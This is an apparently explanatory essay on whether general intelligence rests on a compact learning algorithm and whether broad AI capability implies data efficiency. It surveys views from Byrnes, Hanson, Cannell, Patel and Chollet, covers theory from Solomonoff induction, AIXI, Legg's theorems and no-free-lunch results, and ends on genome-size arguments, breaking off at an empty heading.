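# Whether general intelligence is compact, and whether broad capability brings data efficiency with it

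## What the claims mean and who holds them

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals or learn skills across many unlike domains, including ones the learner wasn't prepared for. People have a good deal of it, since brains of roughly the same design learn to farm, drive and do mathematics. Today's most capable AI models have some of it too, but they needed far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, and researchers disagree about what that difference means. Some think general intelligence is compact, meaning that it rests on a short learning algorithm that takes little compute to run, and that any system with that algorithm would learn from about as little data as people do. Others think generality consists of many skills and a great deal of knowledge, or that a system can become broadly capable long before it becomes data-efficient. Data efficiency, which many papers call "sample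 efficiency", is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

Forecasters care because the same facts support very different expectations. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while the makers of self-driving cars train their systems for years on billions of miles. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, contrasts two readings of such gaps. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI built on the brain's principles might behave, thinks current algorithms are far from what the brain does and expects someone to find a much better one. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly human generality) isn't close at all, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes objected in the comments that the two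 positions sounded compatible, and he has a point, since an algorithm can be both hard to find and enormously powerful. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* rejects the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share, and attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons, small models and known differences in training.

The dispute mixes two claims. Compactness is the claim that general intelligence consists of something simple, such as a short learning algorithm. Bundling is the claim that whatever produces capability across domains also produces data efficiency. Neither claim entails the other. A short learning algorithm can need a lot of data, as the training procedures of current language models do. And a learner might need few examples only because it starts with a huge number of built-in assumptions, which would not make it compact.

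### What "compact" can mean

"Compact" has at least three senses in these arguments, and people mix them up. An algorithm can be short to describe. Mathematicians define this precisely as Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. An algorithm can also be a single mechanism that handles every domain itself instead of passing each to a specialised part. Or it can take little computing power to train and run, which is the sense that matters for whether AGI will need a data centre.

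AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined around 2000, shows how much these senses can differ. A few lines of mathematics specify it completely. AIXI considers every program that could have generated its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. No computer can run it, because considering infinitely many programs would take infinite computation. AIXI would, however, use data efficiently. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* noted that its prediction method needs a lot of data only when the thing to learn is enormously complex.

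Whether AIXI is a single mechanism is debatable. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* (2022), another LessWrong essay, uses "compact" mostly to mean "non-composite" and denies that AIXI is compact in that sense, even if its Kolmogorov complexity looks low. This is presumably because AIXI works by consulting infinitely many other programs. One could answer that AIXI does exactly the same thing in every domain, and that no more uniform mechanism is conceivable.

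An ordinary engineered system can also be compact in one sense and not in another. A game-playing program could store a table of situations with a good move for each, and meet any new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. The rule is short and the lookup takes little computation, but the table has to be about as large as the variety of situations in the game. Similarly, the code that trains a neural network may be brief, while the trained network may contain trillions of numbers. It therefore matters whether someone is calling the learner compact or what it turns into. Most people who believe in a simple core of intelligence mean the learner, and they can accept that an educated mind is huge and untidy.

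### Where the count of data begins

Data efficiency has three senses, which differ in when we start counting the data. A large language model that has to write programs in a language new to it can illustrate all three.

From-scratch data efficiency counts all the data used to train a model, including the data from pretraining, the first and broad phase in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. By this measure the model is very inefficient. Marginal data efficiency counts only the extra data the model needs after pretraining to become fluent in the new language. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, thinks the model does badly here too. He says each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning, after which the model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each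 practice task. Patel points out that a person who already knows how to program doesn't need a hundred professors to pick up another language.

The model can instead be given the manual for the new language in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. How few examples it then needs is its in-context data efficiency. By this measure, the model can look very good. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a leading model will often pick up a novel notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once.

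The same system is therefore inefficient or quick to learn depending on where the count begins. The essay concludes that "sample efficiency" has no clear meaning until the learner's priors are specified. A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees the data, whether evolution or a programmer built it in or the learner acquired it earlier. That seems right, but comparisons between people and machines can still be useful, provided both counts start at comparable points. The parties disagree about where those points are, and most of all about how much of evolution's work to include in the human count.

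They also disagree about what to count. Some learning systems build a world model, a learned simulator of their environment, and practise inside it, so that a little real experience yields a lot of training. Byrnes is wary of calling this data efficiency when comparing such systems with people. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which trained on 40 million games against itself. If somebody showed that 100 of those games taught it the rules and that the rest could have been simulated internally, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still cite the 40 million, because replaying a game mentally also uses up a person's lifetime, and they can't attend to the world while doing it. An engineer short of real driving data would cite the 100. Neither is wrong, but they will reach opposite conclusions about whether the gap between people and machines is closing.

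### One mechanism or many

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* sets out two hypotheses about how a general intelligence might work inside. The compact hypothesis is that some algorithms, not assembled from narrower ones, can efficiently find good solutions in all real-world domains. Random search will eventually find an item in any finite list, but a search that halves a sorted list at each step finds it far faster, and only something like the second would count as efficient. The paper also allows weaker versions, in which the algorithms work for most important problems, or work better on problems that are more likely to arise.

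According to the ensemble hypothesis, no such algorithm exists, or any that does is too slow to be useful. A general intelligence would instead combine many narrow optimisers, each suited to some class of problems. It may already have these optimisers or create them when it meets a new kind of problem. Engineers would improve it by changing how it selects, generates and coordinates them.

The two hypotheses differ most plainly over transfer, the extent to which getting better at one thing makes a system better at others. Under the compact hypothesis, a real improvement to the predictive algorithm improves predictions in many domains at once, including some the system has never met, and a system that predicts superbly everywhere is a realistic goal. Under the ensemble hypothesis, a system gets good at predicting in a domain by learning that domain, and the work starts over with the next one.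 The author applies this difference to takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In domains where predictions earn money the way bets do, the author finds that each further gain in accuracy is worth exponentially less than the last. With transfer, one improvement earns money across all these domains. Without it, the shrinking returns never add up to much, so takeoff is slow and strongly superhuman systems might never repay their cost.

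It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this argument, because the author calls the essay exploratory, leaves much of the argument to posts not yet published, and concedes that returns can rise steeply where only the best predictor is rewarded. A commenter asked why an AI that can run in parallel shouldn't learn every domain. That question is more relevant now, because AI companies have since tried to do something close to this.

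Another commenter thought the contrast conflated two kinds of mind. One has a fixed set of specialised skills and is nearly helpless outside them. The other has a general way of growing new specialised skills, which makes it widely adaptable even though it doesn't rely on a single process for everything. The author replied that the ensemble hypothesis had mostly meant the adaptable kind, and that a better skill-growing process makes a mind learn new domains faster without making it more accurate in those it has already learned. This matters for bundling because learning a new domain faster is marginal data efficiency. An adaptable ensemble could be as data-efficient as a person, so finding specialised parts in a mind or a model doesn't show that it learns slowly. The commenter also cautioned that even a learner with a single, perfectly uniform mechanism has to store what it learns about particular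 arrangements of chess pieces, which won't help it at Go.

### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Some definitions of intelligence include efficiency and others don't, and some disagreements about whether broad capability brings data efficiency are really about which definition to use. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, starts from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "Intelligence measures an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This definition leaves out efficiency, so an agent that needed a thousand lifetimes of experience before it could do anything would score as high as one that needed a week, provided they ended up equally able.

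Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of that institute, set a stricter standard. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) he started from optimisation power, a system's ability to steer events towards outcomes it prefers, and proposed dividing it by the resources the system uses, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the system. The requirement of breadth rules out Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. The requirement of efficiency rules out natural selection, which produces designs in every domain that affects reproduction but needs millions of actual experiments to do so. Natural selection shows that, in principle, an optimiser can be broad without being efficient.

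Yudkowsky's definition still leaves open whether broad capability brings data efficiency with it. It requires a system to use resources economically but doesn't specify which ones. These could include data, computation, energy and the designers' labour, and there is no agreed rate of exchange among them. A model that wasted data but made up for it by serving billions of users at low cost might do well or badly depending on how the resources were counted. The economist Robin Hanson objected at the time that dividing by "resources" made little sense. He preferred to describe how output on each task responds to each input, as economists do with a factory, and he thought the hard part was deciding which tasks and inputs to group together. His approach seems more useful for studying data efficiency because it treats data as a separate input.

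François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles on which laboratories now test their models, went furthest towards building data efficiency into the definition of intelligence. In 2019 he defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure corrects for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it received, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise for a similar time on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by programming in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. Given enough stored situations, the game-playing table described above would beat any opponent, but it would have learned almost nothing that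 carries over to another game.

Bundling is true by definition if we use "intelligence" as Chollet does. A system that could do every office job but needed a huge number of examples to learn each one would have great skill but, in his terms, little intelligence. That is a legitimate way to use the word, and Chollet doesn't claim it is the only correct one. But it doesn't help a forecaster predict how such a system would affect employment or the pace of research, which is what most people want to know. Bundling is an empirical claim only under a definition like Legg and Hutter's or Yudkowsky's, so assertions and denials of it are best read with that kind of definition in mind.

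Chollet's view also shows that data efficiency and compactness are separate issues. He puts efficiency at the centre of intelligence but rejects the idea of a universal algorithm. If there were one, he reasons, AI would be a closed-ended problem, and reverse-engineering the brain might be the shortest way to solve it. He thinks human intelligence is more like physical fitness, which is surprisingly adaptable but still specialised for a narrow range of conceivable tasks.

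### Four views

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found and that language models lack. By his standard, an AGI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. Groups of people do such things, and he offers the human brain as proof that some algorithm can. He thinks language models compensate for lacking the core with enormous computation and a great deal of engineering, and will never reach that standard. A system with the core could start out knowing little and work out how to do industrial design or use a new robot arm, as a person would, without a separate project to adapt it. Byrnes claims all three kinds of compactness, since he thinks the algorithm is simple enough to fit in a small genome, more or less uniform across the cortex,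 and trainable from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. He answers the objection that someone would already have found it by saying that good ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, and cites wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about causes. His view derives from Yudkowsky's, though he puts less weight than Yudkowsky did on AI systems that improve themselves. Yudkowsky held a different view in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", written in the early 2000s, which described general intelligence as a large system of interdependent, specialised parts and criticised the search for one simple principle behind thought.

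A second group sees generality as accumulated skills and knowledge. Hanson defended this position in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, and they debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into the design of minds could carry one project far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected capable machines to come from many modest innovations and large stores of what he called content, most of which competing groups would buy, copy or share. On this view, a mind is powerful because it contains many useful things, as an economy does. The psychologist Steven Pinker reaches a similar view from biology. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he described the mind as a set of computational organs that natural selection shaped for the different problems our ancestors faced. Both men could accept that people learn quickly, but they would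 attribute the speed to the specialised equipment and knowledge a learner already has, and would not expect to find one algorithm that supplies all of it.

Jacob Cannell agrees with Byrnes that the learning algorithm is simple but disagrees about how much computation it needs. In 2015 he proposed that the brain runs a universal learning algorithm and that intelligence comes from the amount of computation behind it. By 2022 he had a formula for this, in which performance is roughly proportional to *P* = *C* × *T*, where *C* is the number of operations per cycle and *T* is the number of training cycles. The formula applies to any design that is flexible and efficient enough and whose capacity keeps pace with its data, and Cannell used it to rank brains and artificial networks on a single scale from the roundworm upwards. He thinks the human brain has no special architecture and is a standard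 primate brain that grew larger and trained for longer. The learning algorithm he proposes is short to describe, but he thinks an efficient general system often ends up containing many specialist subnetworks, so the trained system looks like an ensemble. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes a similar view. It argues that the core of intelligence may be simple and the training code may run to a few hundred lines, but that most of the known ways to save data use more computation on each example. It gives about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from some two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla.

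Patel thinks broad capability has begun to arrive without data efficiency and may go much further without it. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example over the past few years, and thinks their makers have mostly widened and improved the training data. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, but a model can do that reading once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Companies can train models in advance for common office tasks. Jobs that keep presenting unfamiliar problems are harder to train for, and Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. He describes the AI companies' plan for such jobs as automating AI research first and letting the automated researchers solve data efficiency. He leaves open whether that can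 work. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives a much more confident answer. As Byrnes describes their reasoning, better AI gets steadily harder to build, but the research effort supplied by AI systems grows even faster, so the world changes radically within months. Byrnes expects an equally sharp change but thinks they are wrong about its cause.

These views predict different observations, in some cases only by implication.

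| View | What we should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A simple core that nobody has found | Language models keep needing human help with long, open-ended projects, however much data and computation they receive. A new kind of learner then improves in every domain at once, with little training. | A descendant of today's language models founds and runs a large company unaided. |
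| Accumulated skills and knowledge | Progress stays local to the domains where people put in the work, and many small advances add up. | One change to a learning algorithm brings large gains in many unrelated domains, including some with no training data. |
| A short algorithm that is costly to train | Ability follows training computation without radical changes of design. Data efficiency improves with better priors, larger models and more computation per example. | A system learns as a child does, from an untrained start, on consumer hardware. |
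| Broad capability first, data efficiency later | Models take over more and more kinds of paid work while each new skill still requires a large supply of examples. | The data needed for a new skill falls in step with breadth, or breadth stalls until it does. |

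## What mathematics says about short universal learners

Each of these views assumes something about whether one short rule could learn in every domain. Such a rule has existed in theory since 1964, when Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published a method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. The method is about as general as a method can be and needs very little data, but no computer can run it. Much of the later theory concerns how much of this generality and data efficiency a real machine could keep.

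### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff treated data as a string of zeros and ones and assumed only that some computer program generates it. His predictor starts by giving every possible program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that this weight is also the chance of writing the program by flipping a coin for every bit. As data arrive, the predictor drops the programs whose output disagrees with them and predicts with the rest. If programs with 90 percent of the remaining weight output a one next, the predictor gives a one a 90 percent probability.

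Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A program that repeats "01" forever might take 10 bits, and one that prints "01" four times and then only ones might take 18 (both lengths are invented). The second symbol rules out a very short program that prints only zeros. The other two fit the data, but the 10-bit program has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the 18-bit one. If no other programs remained, the predictor would assign a probability of 256/257, or 99.6 percent, to the next symbol being zero.

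In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this predictor's errors have a finite total, however long the data run on. Let *K* be the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, here the length of the shortest program that computes the source's own probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the probability the predictor gives the next symbol and the probability the source gives it, and square that difference. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, state the limit on the sum of these squares:

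total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K* ≈ 0.35 × *K*

For a source of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error can't exceed about 347. Giving a 50 percent chance to a symbol that was certain produces a squared error of 0.25, so we should expect at most about 1,386 errors that bad, even in billions of symbols. For a source of one million bits, about the length of 20,000 words of plain text, the limit is about 346,574, or nearly 1.4 million such errors. The limit grows in proportion to the complexity of the source, whatever the data are about.

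The reason is simple when the source involves no chance. If the predictor always bets on the likelier symbol, every wrong bet eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight, so after *m* wrong bets at most 2⁻ᵐ of the weight is left. The true program is never eliminated, and its weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so *m* can be at most *K*, which is 1,000 wrong bets for a 1,000-bit source.

Hutter and his co-authors conclude that the method learns any computable sequence "with only the absolute minimum amount of data". This slightly overstates the method's data efficiency, because the bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. A source can behave simply for a million symbols and then change. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that the bound on total errors guarantees nothing about any particular prediction.

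*K* also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that number can be large compared with a short program. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff saw this dependence as a way to include prior knowledge. A researcher can add brief definitions of concepts that are likely to be useful, which shortens the description of the true source and so reduces the errors. He also considered a system that has learned to answer questions about algebra and suddenly gets questions about linguistics. Its errors rise again, because a source that covers both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers algebra alone. Even the ideal learner therefore has to learn linguistics, and algebra helps only to the extent that the two subjects share structure. A simple core of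 intelligence that could learn every new domain from almost no data would do more than Solomonoff induction does.

### From prediction to action

AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier, extends Solomonoff's predictor to choose actions. Each candidate program takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. AIXI compares actions by the total reward expected after each one, up to some horizon, assuming that it will keep choosing by the same rule.

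Hutter and his co-authors call AIXI optimal "in some sense" in an arbitrary unknown environment, but the error bound covers only predictions about what follows from the actions AIXI takes. It doesn't guarantee that AIXI learns about actions it never tries. An agent that wrongly expects a door to lead to disaster may never open it, and so never get the data that would correct the mistake. Efficient prediction therefore doesn't automatically give efficient learning by trial and error, which is closer to what a robot or an office worker has to do.

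Within prediction, though, Solomonoff's method does combine universality with data efficiency, which fits the bundling claim. But it requires unlimited computation. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and some of them run forever without printing another symbol. Deciding which programs to keep requires knowing which will eventually print another symbol, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. A computer can approach the correct probabilities by running more programs for longer, but it cannot calculate how close it has come.

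### Why a computable predictor can't be both short and fully universal

In 2006 Legg proved, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, that a computable predictor cannot be both short and highly general. He counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, no matter how much data and computation it uses first. Even by this lenient standard, a computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must be at least about *n* bits long.

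The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that it can't learn. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing all the earlier symbols, so the predictor is wrong every time. The program that generates the sequence is the predictor plus a few lines that flip its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A 500-bit predictor must therefore fail on some sequence that a program of little more than 500 bits can generate. A predictor that learns every sequence generated by programs of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long.

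Solomonoff's rule fits into a few lines without contradicting the theorem, because Legg's construction has to run the predictor in order to flip its output, and nobody can run Solomonoff's. A sequence that defeats Solomonoff's predictor exists, but no program generates it, so it falls outside the class that the method can learn. The rule is short because it includes no method for finding which programs will keep printing.

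Legg also showed that a predictor of slightly more than *n* bits is enough. His example runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and stores the number of them that go on printing for ever, so that it can stop waiting for the others. That number takes about *n* bits to write down, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's length. The theorem doesn't support Hanson's or Pinker's picture of intelligence as a large store of skills and content, because these bits only record how many programs print for ever and contain no knowledge of chess, faces or grammar.

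The theorem also matters less in practice than it first appears to, because the sequences that require a long predictor are all extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that one small predictor of fixed length can learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol appears within 2ⁿ steps, which surely includes anything a physical machine could keep producing. After *n* symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and follows the first one on its list that fits the symbols so far. After only 100 symbols, this takes more than 10⁶⁰ steps. A short predictor can therefore be general enough for any realistic world, but this one is far too slow to use. No predictor can be both universal and fast, because flipping each of its predictions produces a sequence it fails to learn, and computing that sequence takes hardly longer per symbol than making the predictions.

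Legg also showed that, for large *n*, no one can prove that a particular predictor is able to learn every sequence up to complexity *n*. If such a proof existed, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That program would be short, since it needs little more than the rules of proof and the number *n*, so it would be a short description of the predictor. But a predictor this powerful has no short description, so the proof can't exist. Legg estimates that this limit takes effect at an *n* of around 1,000, and he concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This limit doesn't apply to his small, slow predictor because it only has to learn sequences that can be computed fast enough.

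### The no-free-lunch theorem and the structure of real data

A different theorem seems to rule out general learners. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learners do equally well when we average over every possible problem. Suppose a learner has seen the yes-or-no labels of three objects and must guess the label of a fourth. For every possible world in which the fourth label is yes, there is another that matches it on the first three labels but in which the fourth is no. If all these worlds are equally likely, any method is right half the time. A related theorem by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David shows that for every learner there is a task on which it does badly and some other learner does perfectly. People often cite such results as proof that each kind of problem needs its own specialised method, which would favour the ensemble hypothesis.

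Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems do not resemble a random draw from all possible ones. Almost all possible data strings are incompressible, and fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. They prove that a model can beat chance on randomly labelled data only by storing labels, so its advantage per example is at most roughly its length divided by the number of examples. A model of a million bits, given 100 million random labels, could gain about a hundredth of a bit on each. This agrees with Solomonoff's bound, which is not useful for a random string because *K* is then about as large as the string. Real data do compress, often heavily, and a learner that prefers simple explanations can exploit that.

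They also looked for this preference in ordinary neural networks. In one experiment, they turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into an image, with one pixel for each column, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Such networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related. The network predicted well even though that assumption was false here. They used its compressed size to calculate an upper limit on its error rate, and this limit was close to the actual rate, so a preference for simple solutions could account for most of its success. In another experiment, the probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave to number sequences fell exponentially as the formulas behind them grew more complex. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, its predecessor, tended to produce simple, repetitive strings.

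I think this answers the objection that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a single general learner. It is much weaker evidence that such a learner would need as little data as a person. GPT-3 was strongly biased toward simplicity and still needed an enormous amount of text. Goldblum and his co-authors point out that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. As a result, transformers can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well, and they tend to learn unreliable shortcuts on problems with a recursive structure.

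Bennett (2025), in *How to Build Conscious Machines*, disputes the preference for simplicity. He argues that the length of a description depends on whatever interprets it, and that with a suitable interpreter any rule can have an equally short form. He proposes that a learner instead choose the rule that fits the data while ruling out as little else as possible. In his experiments, such learners generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of learners that chose the simplest form. He agrees that simple rules usually generalise well in practice, and attributes this to processes such as natural selection, which tend to give useful rules simple forms. His objection is strongest for small machines and short programs, where the choice of language can outweigh everything else. A short algorithm could learn very slowly if the world were complicated to describe in its internal language.

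### Why structure might make learning feasible

Even if the world is compressible, a learner may not be able to find the compressed description. Tomaso Poggio, who studies learning in brains and machines at MIT, and Gabrieli argue in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (2026) that what makes this possible is that the functions worth learning are sparse and compositional, meaning that they consist of many small steps, each of which depends on only a few inputs. They say this follows from efficient computability, because a computer that calculates something in a reasonable time does it through a manageable number of simple operations.

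Structure can greatly reduce both the length of a rule's description and the number of examples needed to identify it. An unstructured rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 30 switches is a table with 2³⁰ entries, over a billion, and seeing some of them reveals nothing about the others. A rule could instead combine the switches in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, like a knockout tournament. It would then consist of 29 small rules with four entries each, or 116 entries in all, plus a description of how they fit together. A few hundred well-chosen examples could contain enough information to identify it. Poggio and Gabrieli think this kind of structure is why deep networks, which also compute in layers, suit real data so well.

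But encryption shows that efficient computability isn't enough. A modern cipher is fast to compute and consists of small steps, so it is compositional in this sense. Suppose a source uses a known cipher with a secret 128-bit key to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Solomonoff's predictor would make little more than 128 mistakes before it in effect found the key. If the cipher is secure, a real computer does no better than chance however many examples it is given, because it would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

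Poggio and Gabrieli therefore need a second principle, which they call genericity. It holds that the functions we care about respond to small changes steadily enough that a partly correct model gets useful hints about how to improve. Cipher designers try to remove these hints. Poggio and Gabrieli admit that genericity is more conjectural than compositionality, and I think their argument depends mostly on it. The success of neural networks suggests that much of the world provides such hints, but it doesn't show how much data a learner needs to use them.

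### Trading computation for data

Considering more candidate explanations requires little extra data but much more computation. Goldblum and colleagues give an example with ordinary models. If an engineer trained 100 million different models and picked the best one using 20,000 test examples, that model's error rate on new data would be less than 3.4 percentage points higher than on the test, with a probability above 99 percent. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, while the number of training runs grows in proportion to the number of models. So a system with enough computation could contain a huge collection of specialised methods and choose among them without using much data.

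Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised in the 1970s, applies the same idea to programs. It runs all programs in parallel but gives each a share of the computing time proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the program's length in bits, so short programs get much more. If a program of *L* bits reproduces the data in *t* steps, the search will find a program that does so within about 2ᴸ × *t* steps. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, gives the corresponding measure of complexity as *L* + log *t*, so one more bit of program counts as much as a doubling of the running time. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure can be computed.

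The amounts of data and computation needed grow very differently with the length of the source. The table assumes a source without randomness whose shortest program runs for 1,000 steps.

| Length of the source | Most wrong bets by Solomonoff's predictor | Steps for Levin search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 40 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 60 bits | 60 | about 10²¹ |
| 1,000 bits | 1,000 | about 10³⁰⁴ |
| 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 | a number with over 300,000 digits |

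A fast processor could complete the 40-bit search, but no physical computer could finish the 1,000-bit search, even though 1,000 bits is only a couple of lines of text. Blind search through programs is therefore not a practical route to human-level data efficiency. Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI has the same problem, because its computation before each action doubles with every extra bit of program length it allows.

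In this setting, good starting assumptions save far more computation than data. If a learner starts with concepts that shorten the description of the true source from 60 bits to 40, it avoids at most 20 wrong predictions, but its search takes about a millionth of the computation. This may be why a newborn animal or a pretrained model can learn things that a blank system of the same size can't, even when its starting assumptions contain few bits.

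Giving up some universality also saves computation. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends Solomonoff's guarantees to narrower sets of hypotheses, which take less computation to handle. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and others published a program that approximates AIXI in this way, by assuming that what comes next depends on a limited stretch of recent history. It learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker without any code specific to those games. Franz thought the program was an impressive step but doubted that it would extend much further, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

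Other approximations keep one best explanation instead of averaging over many, and Legg notes that they use data much less efficiently than Solomonoff's method. Each mistake is guaranteed to eliminate only one explanation, whereas a mistake by Solomonoff's predictor removes half of the remaining weight. For a 20-bit source, the guaranteed maximum rises from 20 mistakes to around two million.

### What theory leaves to observation

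Broad capability doesn't mathematically guarantee data efficiency, at least if a general learner is one that eventually learns everything in some wide class. If we added a line of code to Legg's small predictor that made it ignore the first billion symbols, it could still learn every sequence it could learn before. It would be just as general and hardly any longer, but its data efficiency would be terrible. Solomonoff's method shows that a short, general learner can also need very little data. If broad capability does bring data efficiency in practice, the reason must lie in the methods that are feasible on real hardware and the kind of world they have to learn.

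Theory also cannot provide the minimum amount of data a learner needs for driving or programming, which is the number forecasters would most like to have. That minimum depends on how complex the task is relative to what the learner already assumes, and there is no general way to compute this kind of complexity, called Kolmogorov complexity. Writing a short program for something shows that it is simple, but beyond a certain size nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. A more compact model of driving would therefore show that driving is simpler than we thought, but failing to find one wouldn't show that learning to drive requires as much data as today's systems use.

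People are the best evidence that a far smaller amount can be enough. The brain runs on limited hardware and finds usable structure in a few years of experience. Under the theory, either an excellent general algorithm or an ordinary one with very good starting assumptions could explain this, and only biology can show how much of each a newborn has.

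## What the brain and its evolution show

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, counts about 100 billion neurons in an adult brain with at least a thousand connections (synapses) each, or at least 100 trillion connections. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 100 billion, so a full list of which neuron connects to which would need at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or some 460 terabytes, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

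A genome can specify every connection in a very small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome of 100 million base pairs could list them all many times over. The human genome is only about 30 times longer, but the human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons, so people can't inherit most of their connections. A genome of that size has room for a learning procedure, rules that guide the growth of the wiring, and drives such as hunger and fear. Development and experience have to determine the rest.

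The space available for the brain is also smaller than 750 megabytes. Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at DeepMind, pointed out to Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that a great deal of the genome goes towards having working cells at all, and that people share much of it with yeast. (Patel's own figure of three gigabytes would be right only if each base pair took up a whole byte.)

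### What the size of the genome limits

Byrnes relies on this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* when he calls the brain's algorithm simple. He is right if "simple" means short to describe, but the genome sets only a loose limit on the algorithm's length. At 50 characters a line, the genome's 750 megabytes would hold 15 million lines of code, while the training code of a language model may run to a few hundred. The genome has room for one elegant algorithm, or for an algorithm and ten thousand special-purpose circuits. The length of an animal's genome also doesn't track its abilities. The human genome is about average in length for a mammal, and one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long.

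The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in, as with Kolmogorov complexity. A genome does nothing until an egg cell reads it, so a count of base pairs leaves out any information that the cell's machinery and the womb contribute. The missing information is probably small, since the same machinery also builds livers and it is hard to see how it would contain much about learning. But without it, nobody could run the 750 megabytes on a computer.

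AIXI shows that limiting the length of an algorithm's description doesn't limit the computation it needs, so Byrnes's belief that one gaming graphics card would be enough has to rest on separate arguments about what neurons compute. A short description can also be hard to find. Zador estimates that natural selection drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers can search more cleverly, but *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that nobody has yet turned simulated evolution into a systematic way of discovering powerful network designs. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that language models took many years of research to develop, even though he thought a 30-page guide could explain how they work. He added that the brain looks far more complex to him than a language model does.

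### How much skill a small code can hold

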